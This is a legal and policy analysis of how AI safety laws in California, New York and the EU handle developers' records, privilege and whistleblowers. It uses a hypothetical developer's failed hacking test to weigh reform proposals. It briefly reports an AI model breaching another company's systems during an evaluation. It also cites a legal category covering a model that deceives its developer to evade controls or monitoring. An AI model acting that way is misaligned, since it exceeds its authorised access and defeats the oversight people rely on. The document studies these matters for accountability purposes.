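California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

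| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must write | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Largely the same | Technical documentation, a safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports, key decisions about risk |
| How long they must keep it | Five years, but only for text they black out of published documents | Largely the same | Ten years for most documentation, five for incident records |
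| Who sees it | The public, except for incident reports and assessments of internal use, which go to a state office | The public and a state office, on similar lines | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries at most |
| What they may black out | Trade secrets and anything that would harm security or public safety or break another law | Largely the same | Commercial secrets and details of safeguards, in public versions only |
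| Privileged material | No provision | No provision | No provision |

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside testers and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

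A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

If Larkfield were large enough, and its hacking tests were part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the limit of 5 harmful answers in 100 would probably belong in the framework it published under the Act, and the score of 12 in its published report. Anyone could compare the two, and California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million from Larkfield for breaking its own framework. But Larkfield decides how precise its framework is, and a cautious lawyer would advise against publishing a number it might later want to ignore.

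SB 53's retention rule covers only published documents that a developer has redacted. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. The Act does not require it to keep the test logs, drafts or full assessment behind a published summary. Unless it expected a dispute, Larkfield could apparently publish its summary, let its ordinary retention policy erase the underlying records, and still comply with the Act. A broker-dealer that erased its business messages this way would break the law.

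California's earlier proposals were stricter than the signed Act. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and then convened experts to suggest a replacement. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Under the signed Act, developers only have to describe how they approach using outside assessors. According to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of internally used models confidential. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

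### Which incidents developers must report

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to say who saw the first warning or who decided to continue.

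Many serious events would not qualify. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach could qualify only under the fourth category, since no injuries are known. Larkfield might not have to report the attack on the hospital, because criminals were directing the model and the damage may have been well below the threshold.

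Outsiders will not see the reports either, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may pass them to other agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The totals could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but nobody could use them to check one company's account.

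### Employees who report problems

SB 53 also protects some employees who know what the documents leave out. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence them or punish them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

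The law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not those who tell journalists or outside researchers. This limit matters for the three safety employees OpenAI fired in October 2026, whose complaint partly concerns their work with outside researchers. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection late in the process, although AI companies often use contractors to test models.

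Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must give the person who complained monthly updates and share complaints and responses every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses. After the Boeing case, a record like this would be valuable to shareholders because it would make it hard for directors to argue that they had never heard of a problem. But the Act does not require the quarterly report to be in writing, so a company could deliver it orally.

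It is unclear whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports something a company lawyer said. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, exempts employers' rules that protect lawyer-client confidentiality. The new section added by SB 53 has no such exemption. An employee could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose, but a court would probably want clearer wording before deciding that SB 53 had weakened the privilege. The employee can avoid the problem by reporting the underlying facts, such as a failed test, and leaving out the lawyer's advice.

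Elsewhere, whistleblower protections are more general. New York's labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US securities law protects people who report to the SEC, which would help an AI company's employee mainly if the company had misled investors.

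### How New York's law changed

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a better rule on test records than any existing law. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. With such records, an investigator could rerun Larkfield's 100 test requests and check whether the model complied with 12.

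Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of its text with wording modelled on SB 53. The amendments appear to have removed the rule on repeatable tests. They also help developers, who can prepare much the same documents for both states.

New York still sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, against California's 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking companies for files. California's emergency office has little such experience.

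### The EU's longer list

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask for the documentation at any time. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The representative's copy would still exist if a US company's copy disappeared.

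Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, both almost entirely unredacted. They also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and explain the causes.

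Under the chapter, signatories must also keep track of the key decisions they make in assessing and handling risk. Neither state law has a comparable duty. OpenAI's choice to resume its evaluations on 7 July 2026 looks like the kind of decision the drafters had in mind. But signatories may wait to assemble this information until the AI Office asks for it. A company could therefore offer an explanation written months after the decision, which is much weaker evidence than a note written that day.

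The public gets less information than in California. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. But the Commission has more leverage because it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU law may also protect less of a US company's legal advice than US law does. In Commission competition cases, the EU's courts protect only communications with independent lawyers who are qualified in the European Economic Area. The Court of Justice set that rule in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) and confirmed in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010) that it excludes in-house lawyers. The AI Office could well argue that the same rule applies to its requests. A memo to Larkfield's board from its general counsel,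 or from a law firm with only American lawyers, might then be privileged under US law but open to EU inspectors.

### Required documents and the advice behind them

A document that a statute requires is hard to withhold as legal advice. Larkfield's published framework is not confidential, and neither is a report it must send to the state. SB 53 lists the permitted reasons for redacting text, and privilege is not one of them. A developer could try to rely on the clause that allows redactions to comply with other laws, but privilege law rarely requires a company to keep advice secret; it only permits it to.

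Drafts are more difficult because courts have disagreed about when privilege covers them. In *In re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1984), the Fourth Circuit held that a client who gives lawyers information for a public document cannot expect privilege to cover that information or the details underlying it. In *Schenet v. Anderson* (1988), a federal judge in Michigan held that privilege still covers anything in a draft that did not reach the final version. Suppose a draft of Larkfield's report gave the score of 12 and the published version said only that the model had performed acceptably. Under the Michigan approach, the draft's wording could stay secret, but Larkfield would have to disclose the score if asked in a lawsuit, because the score itself is a fact.

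SB 53 may even make some discussions easier to protect, because it gives a large developer's framework legal force. In the Vioxx case, checking a draft against a company's own rules did not count as legal advice. A conversation in which Larkfield's general counsel considered whether a score of 12 allowed a release would probably be privileged under the D.C. Circuit's test. A court that looks for the conversation's primary purpose might not protect it, especially if the lawyer was really deciding whether to launch.

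California's privilege law could be a further obstacle. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and would presumably do so in state court. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a trial judge could not order a company to show the court a lawyer's opinion letter to determine whether it was privileged. It also held that the privilege covered the whole letter, including the facts in it. The attorney general could still get those facts from witnesses and ordinary records. But it would be much harder to get a court to review documents privately, as happened in the case that exposed the lawyers' role in Meta's research.

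One provision of SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep engineering records. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that relied on its lawyers' approval of the wording to show good faith would probably lose privilege over their advice, so a careful developer would try to use only its engineers' records, which it would need to have kept.

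### Attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Congress has repeatedly considered pre-empting state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

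The next attempt was a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Those laws would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), but none had displaced the state laws by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

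If Congress suspended SB 53 in 2027, developers might argue that they no longer had to keep the unredacted text of documents they published in 2026, so investigators might be unable to obtain it.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

Federal prosecutors have meanwhile started to ask about AI records without a new statute. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how they should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order from September requires. The label is misleading, because the statutory definition behind it covers a lot of ordinary business software.

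*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the AI system's behaviour and of what people told it to do, what they decided, what warnings there were and how they acted. Prosecutors may also ask whether people independent of the project could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

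The memorandum singles out zero data retention, in which the provider of an AI model does not store the prompts it receives or the outputs it returns. Companies often have good reasons for this, such as protecting medical records. Prosecutors are to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patient notes could probably justify zero data retention more easily than a company whose AI agents sign contracts.

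Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. It can still change what companies do, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. They may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. A company will find it harder to earn that credit if it can't show what its managers knew.

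Its reach is limited, however, because unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not in itself a crime and the department does not intend to act as a general regulator of AI. If Larkfield's release was reckless but lawful, prosecutors may never open a case that would let them ask about its records.

Under the department's Justice Manual, which the memorandum supplements, prosecutors already should not ask companies to waive privilege, and companies earn credit for disclosing relevant facts instead. Neither the department's announcement nor Smalley's report mentions any change to that policy. A company could therefore satisfy prosecutors with its test logs, approval records and messages while keeping its lawyers' advice private.

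A company whose lawyers' interview notes are the only detailed account of its decisions would be in a much worse position. It could describe the interviews to prosecutors and risk a waiver, as General Cable's lawyers did, or say little and appear unable to explain itself. This gives a company a selfish reason to write down its safety decisions when it makes them, in a document that isn't meant for a lawyer.

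### The White House's 30 withheld records

The public may not be able to get the safety information that developers share with the government. In 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary framework under which AI companies let the government review their models before release. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that Kalbers used to seek Volkswagen's documents. It sued in federal court in Washington in early September, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

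On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, not even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog, summarises the list that the government supplied, which works much like a privilege log:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a cybersecurity statute, and the exemption for internal government communications.
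- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is the record that the government says covers its legal authority. It relied only on the exemption for internal communications.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, the cybersecurity statute and commercial confidentiality, because it had derived the names from companies' customer lists.

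The government can also withhold records under its own legal privileges. The exemption for internal communications covers privileged attorney-client communications, officials' deliberations and the president's communications with close advisers.

Some of these grounds look stronger than others. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but that exemption covers only properly classified information, and officials had sent 28 of the records to private companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, a category that a list of customers does not obviously fit. Under the same Act, sharing this information does not waive privilege, which makes it one of the few exceptions to the rule against selective waiver. The commercial ground seems reasonable for the names, but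 it would not justify withholding the framework's requirements.

The privilege claim over the framework could also weaken if officials circulated it widely. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development that officials had distributed well beyond the president's advisers. Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, took a similar approach in a New York case about a legal memo on military strikes against boats. He held that the government can waive the privilege for presidential communications by sharing a document too widely, and that a judge may ask in private who has seen it. A judge in Washington need not follow him, and a valid national security claim would keep the framework secret anyway.

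Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the framework's legal basis, the list of trusted partners and the terms of a related clearinghouse, so even a complete victory would produce no test results. Finding out whether officials had warned a developer about a particular model would require a new request. A litigant could also ask the developer for its copy of the records, since FOIA's exemptions apply only to the government, but classified material would remain unavailable.

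Congress can demand records from companies without using FOIA, but the executive branch may resist those demands too. *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) discusses a Justice Department opinion that executive privilege may cover a president's communications with private advisers. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, but the White House could cite it to oppose a subpoena for messages in which an AI executive advised the president on whether a model was safe to release.

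## Proposed reforms and what each would make checkable

The new AI laws have no provisions on privilege, and the proposals to strengthen them rarely discuss it. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers does not mention privilege. ARI, an advocacy group, joined others in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026), but their letter does not address what a company's lawyers could withhold from the auditors. Most of the tested ideas come from other industries, mainly chemicals, banking, medicine and aviation.

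### Writing the facts down separately

A legislature could require developers to write a short factual record of each major safety decision and each serious incident, and to keep legal advice in a separate document. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required something similar for test results, and the breach researchers proposed preserving technical evidence automatically. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require some developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. But the main gaps in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach concern people's decisions, for which the best evidence is a note written at the time.

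Chemical plants already have a similar duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires sites that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. They must start within 48 hours and write a report on what happened, what contributed to it and what they recommend. They must review the report with the workers it affects and keep it for five years.

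Larkfield's record could fit on one page. It would list the score of 12, the limit of 5, who saw the result, who approved the release and the reason that person gave.

Lawyers would probably want to draft that page, and no manager who expects a lawsuit will write "I overruled the engineers to keep the launch date." The law could reduce this problem by listing the facts a record must contain, setting a deadline of a few days and requiring the decision-maker to sign it. The stated reason might still be bland, but an investigator could check the score against the test logs and would know whom to question. The law should also state that the record is not privileged. Otherwise Larkfield could cite the KBR case, where a required investigation stayed privileged.

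### Letting regulators read privileged documents

Selective waiver would let Larkfield share its lawyers' work with a regulator and still withhold it from the hospital. The regulator could then see what the lawyers had told the board, which a factual record would not show.

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress passed in 2006, banks can already give privileged information to their regulators during supervision without losing the privilege against anyone else. Banks therefore do not have to choose between satisfying their regulators and protecting their legal advice, according to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at first claimed the same authority although the statute did not name it, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, and Congress added it in 2012. New Hampshire has its own version,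 *Privileges Not Affected by Disclosure* (2013).

It is less clear whether a bank can refuse to share privileged material. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* states that bank regulators can fully interview in-house lawyers and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. The statute does not resolve this because it covers the effect of handing over a document, not whether the bank must do so.

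Companies outside banking take a much bigger risk of losing privilege when they share legal advice with the government. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which K&L Gates cites, the Ninth Circuit held that disclosing privileged communications to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". That decision binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Agreeing to government oversight in advance does not preserve privilege either. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* recounts a First Circuit case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged material to a defence audit agency and argued that its contracts had left it no choice. The court rejected that argument because MIT had chosen to become a contractor. An AI company that shared legal advice under a voluntary safety agreement would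 have an even weaker argument that it had no choice.

A general rule allowing selective waiver nearly became part of Federal Rule of Evidence 502. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2006), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, included the clause in its first version but put it in brackets because it had not decided whether to support it. The committee asked for any statistics or anecdotes showing that the clause would encourage cooperation or make investigations cheaper.

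Government agencies liked the clause, but lawyers' groups opposed it, although it was meant to protect their clients. The groups thought agencies would demand privileged material more often once companies could hand it over safely. According to Compliance Week's *Proposed Evidence Rule Leaves GCs Wary*, the Association of Corporate Counsel feared this even though the Justice Department had just adopted a policy to limit such demands. Opponents also argued that people suing a company would lose evidence they needed.

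The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted unanimously in April 2007 to drop the selective waiver clause, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting of April 12-13, 2007* (2007). Its members could not tell whether companies needed the protection or already had enough reason to cooperate. They were also reluctant to impose selective waiver on state courts, most of which rejected it. They sent Congress a draft statute without recommending for or against it, and Congress enacted Rule 502 in 2008 without the clause. *The Death of Selective Waiver* (2009) predicted that there would never be a national provision, and Congress has still not passed a general one.

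A rule limited to AI regulators would raise fewer problems, and New York may already have one by accident. Its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. Section 1828(x) covers information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor in "any supervisory or regulatory process". A developer could argue that this includes legal advice it shares with the AI office. A court might well decide that Congress had only banking in mind, so a careful company would want a clearer statute before sharing that advice.

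The hospital would gain nothing directly from such a rule, but it would not lose much, because without the rule Larkfield would probably have withheld the interview notes from the regulator too. The hospital could still demand the ordinary records and question the engineers.

### Credit from prosecutors for disclosing facts

Companies had good reason to fear government pressure. A January 2003 memorandum from Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson let prosecutors consider a company's willingness to waive privilege when deciding whether to charge it. Companies found it hard to refuse to waive it, since an indictment alone can ruin a business. A December 2006 revision required prosecutors to get approval before asking for privileged material.

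In August 2008 Thompson's successor Mark Filip adopted the department's present approach, which rewards companies for disclosing facts rather than for waiving privilege. A company can withhold its lawyers' interview notes, but to get full credit it must disclose any important facts it learned only from those interviews. A 2015 memorandum added that the company must identify the individuals involved in the wrongdoing. Larkfield would therefore have to tell prosecutors that the head of research had overruled the engineers, even if it knew this only through its law firm.

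Disclosing facts from interviews can waive protection. General Cable's lawyers lost protection for their records of 12 interviews this way. The department's policy does not bind the judge in a later lawsuit. A company can reduce the risk by giving prosecutors its logs, messages and a list of witnesses instead of describing what each witness said, but only if it kept the logs and messages.

Filip's policy also weakens the old objection to selective waiver, because prosecutors are no longer supposed to demand privileged material. But the policy is only internal guidance, so a later administration could reverse it. It also helps only when prosecutors suspect a crime, and they may not suspect one after a reckless but lawful release. An AI regulator could adopt the same policy for its own investigations.

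### Protected reports about mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of its mistakes but not the original evidence. A hospital can send reports of errors to a patient safety organisation, which studies errors from many hospitals. People suing the hospital generally cannot obtain those reports, even if no lawyer helped write them. But the Act does not protect medical records, other original records or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting system.

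Some hospitals have tried to shield incident reports required by state law by putting them into the protected system. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida rejected such arguments in 2014 and 2017. In 2016 the federal health department issued guidance that the Act does not protect records a hospital makes to meet other legal duties. An AI version of the Act would need that rule from the start and would have to list test logs, model transcripts and release approvals as original records.

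Aviation also protects individuals who report safety problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. NASA took on this role because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and, usually, the unions.

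Litigants can sometimes obtain these reports. A federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for an airline's reporting programme in 1997, after a crash near Cali in Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one after a crash in Lexington. A statute for AI would need to settle whether such reports are privileged.

People who report under such schemes often know things that no log contains, although some critics will rightly object that the schemes let careless people escape punishment. A similar scheme might have recorded why OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation on 27 June 2026.

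### An accident investigator

METR could not decide on its own what to examine in the Hugging Face breach, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, sets the scope of its own investigations. It can issue subpoenas, but it cannot write safety rules or punish anyone. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related records until the NTSB takes or releases them.

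The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers join its investigations as parties because it needs their knowledge of the aircraft. Their representatives may not be lawyers for the company or represent insurers or people claiming damages. The board writes its own analysis and publishes much of the factual evidence. Federal law bars litigants from using the board's final report in a damages suit, so companies can cooperate without giving plaintiffs the board's conclusions to use against them in court. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports.

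An AI investigator would find it harder to decide what counts as an accident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not trigger compulsory reporting under California's SB 53. An investigator limited to incidents the Act covers would have had no authority to look into it. The law should probably include serious unauthorised access to other people's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt.

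A small agency might also depend too much on the company's experts and computers, as METR did. But an agency with legal powers could demand more data without waiting for an invitation, and could ask who approved the restart on 7 July. It would still have to respect privilege, so it would learn more by interviewing the staff early than by trying to obtain their lawyers' notes.

### Auditors with access rights

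Auditors could examine a developer's records before anything goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims. They would examine the company's decisions as well as its models, and could see governance records and interview staff. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

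The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best that current AI audits achieve and recommend it as a baseline. The second, which relies less on what the company tells the auditor, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how.

Goyal and colleagues tested what auditors need by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each network could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had. One task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Seeing the model's internal workings mattered most for that task, while data and computing capacity mattered more for measuring unfair treatment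 of two groups. Developers could therefore sometimes offer auditors more data instead of more access.

That trade has limits for questions about AI safety decisions. The experiments did not vary access to documents or company logs, and extra computing capacity will not show an auditor who approved a release.

Privilege could also interfere with audits. A company that shows legal advice to an auditor risks waiving attorney-client privilege, so it will usually remove the advice first. That is acceptable if the facts appear elsewhere. It would be worse if the company's law firm hired the auditor and claimed that the audit itself was privileged, as lawyers handling data breaches do with forensic firms. Legislators could prevent this by requiring that the company hire the auditor directly and that a regulator receive the full report.

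Audits have more political support than the other reforms here. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that promised external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California also passed two laws in September, one to certify independent AI evaluators and the other to register AI auditors.

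Congress has moved more slowly. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft of the Great American AI Act that would require outside audits. Two of the draft's sponsors put audits into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. There are now two competing bills, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The regulator could refuse to approve a model until the developer explained a failed test, which might produce better records than a later lawsuit.

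### Protecting employees who come forward

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager. They could report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A company that punished them for reporting would have to reinstate them, pay double their lost wages and compensate them for other losses. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away.

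The National Whistleblower Center lists the Senate bill and its House counterpart as pending. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but another committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

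The danger standard would be a large improvement for AI staff. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger, rather than a breach of the Act, only if they have reason to fear a catastrophic risk, and an attack on one hospital might fall well short of that.

But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the wording would require a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the company's failure to respond appropriately. The company could then point to almost any response as a defence. Oral briefings would make the failure harder to prove, because an engineer at Larkfield may know that the model failed its test but not what the lawyers told the board or what the board decided. Gitau and colleagues would remove the requirement to prove that the company failed to respond appropriately.

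They would also protect outside evaluators, whom the bill omits because the developer does not employ or pay them. The bill would probably not have protected METR's investigators at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower but, unlike an SEC rule, would not penalise it for making employees sign one. They add that the bill does not expressly stop a company from taking back an employee's shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

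Companies can fairly object that an employee may misunderstand a technical result or reveal a trade secret. The bill limits that risk by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press. It also covers only a "lawful act" and does not address whether passing on a lawyer's confidential advice is lawful.

### The reforms applied to Larkfield

| Reform | What becomes easier to obtain, and for whom | What stays closed |
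|---|---|---|
| Separate factual record | The regulator and the hospital get a dated note of the score and of who approved the release; also the test logs and chat thread, if the law sets a retention period | Interview notes, the oral briefing, and legal advice in the email or minutes |
| Selective waiver | The regulator can read the interview notes, the full email and the full minutes, and hear what the lawyers told the board, if Larkfield agrees | The same privileged material, for the hospital |
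| Credit from prosecutors | Prosecutors get the logs, surviving messages and facts from the interviews | The notes themselves, and everything if prosecutors open no case |
| Protected safety reports | A safety body gets the engineers' accounts; the logs, chat thread and minutes stay as open as before | The protected reports, for the hospital; the lawyers' notes and briefing |
| Accident investigator | The investigator gets the logs and surviving messages and questions the engineers; the public gets much of the factual evidence | The lawyers' notes and briefing |
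| Auditor | The auditor sees the logs and minutes and can test the public summary; the board and perhaps the regulator get the full report | Legal advice, and most of the detail for the public |
| Whistleblower law | A regulator or Congress learns what the engineers know, possibly within days | The lawyers' notes and briefing, unless the engineers were present |

The chat thread is the hardest record to save. Larkfield had deleted it under its 30-day retention policy well before the attack, so no investigator arriving after the attack could get it, whatever their powers. Only a retention rule or an early warning to a regulator would help. If an engineer went to a regulator in the first month, the regulator could open an investigation, and Larkfield would have to stop deleting relevant messages.

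The lawyers' oral briefing would stay confidential under almost every reform. This matters less if the other records are good, because the briefing only described events that the logs, the messages and a signed approval would show more directly. A separate factual record therefore seems the most useful reform, and an auditor could check that Larkfield was keeping one. Selective waiver would reveal the most about whether the lawyers had investigated properly, but its value depends on how willing Larkfield is to share.

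### Whether openness makes companies investigate less

The main argument against these reforms is that companies will investigate less if outsiders can see the results. Courts have relied on this argument since *Upjohn*, but there is little evidence for it. The evidence committee asked for data in 2006 and still considered the question unresolved a year later. The banking statute is not a good test, because banks had strong reasons to cooperate with their regulators even before it passed.

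Environmental audits provide a better test of whether fear of disclosure deters companies from investigating themselves. In the 1990s, some US states made companies' voluntary audits of their own pollution privileged, and others did not. If fear of disclosure had deterred companies, factories in the states with a privilege should have carried out more audits. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed factories in 1998 and found little sign that they did. But the factories reported their own behaviour, and a routine audit is less threatening than an inquiry into a disaster, so the survey does not settle whether a privilege would make AI companies investigate more.

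The interviews with breach lawyers suggest instead that companies keep investigating but commission fewer written reports. AI developers would probably do the same, because they need to know why a model misbehaved. This is an argument for making the factual record compulsory, so that a company can't respond to greater openness by writing less.

Individuals are more easily frightened than companies. American Airlines' programme for pilots to report mistakes lapsed in 2008 because the airline and the union could not agree on when the airline could discipline a pilot who had made a report. The programme, like Volkswagen's amnesty, had depended on protecting the employee. A legislature that wants AI engineers to speak candidly may therefore achieve more by protecting their jobs than by protecting their employer's legal files.
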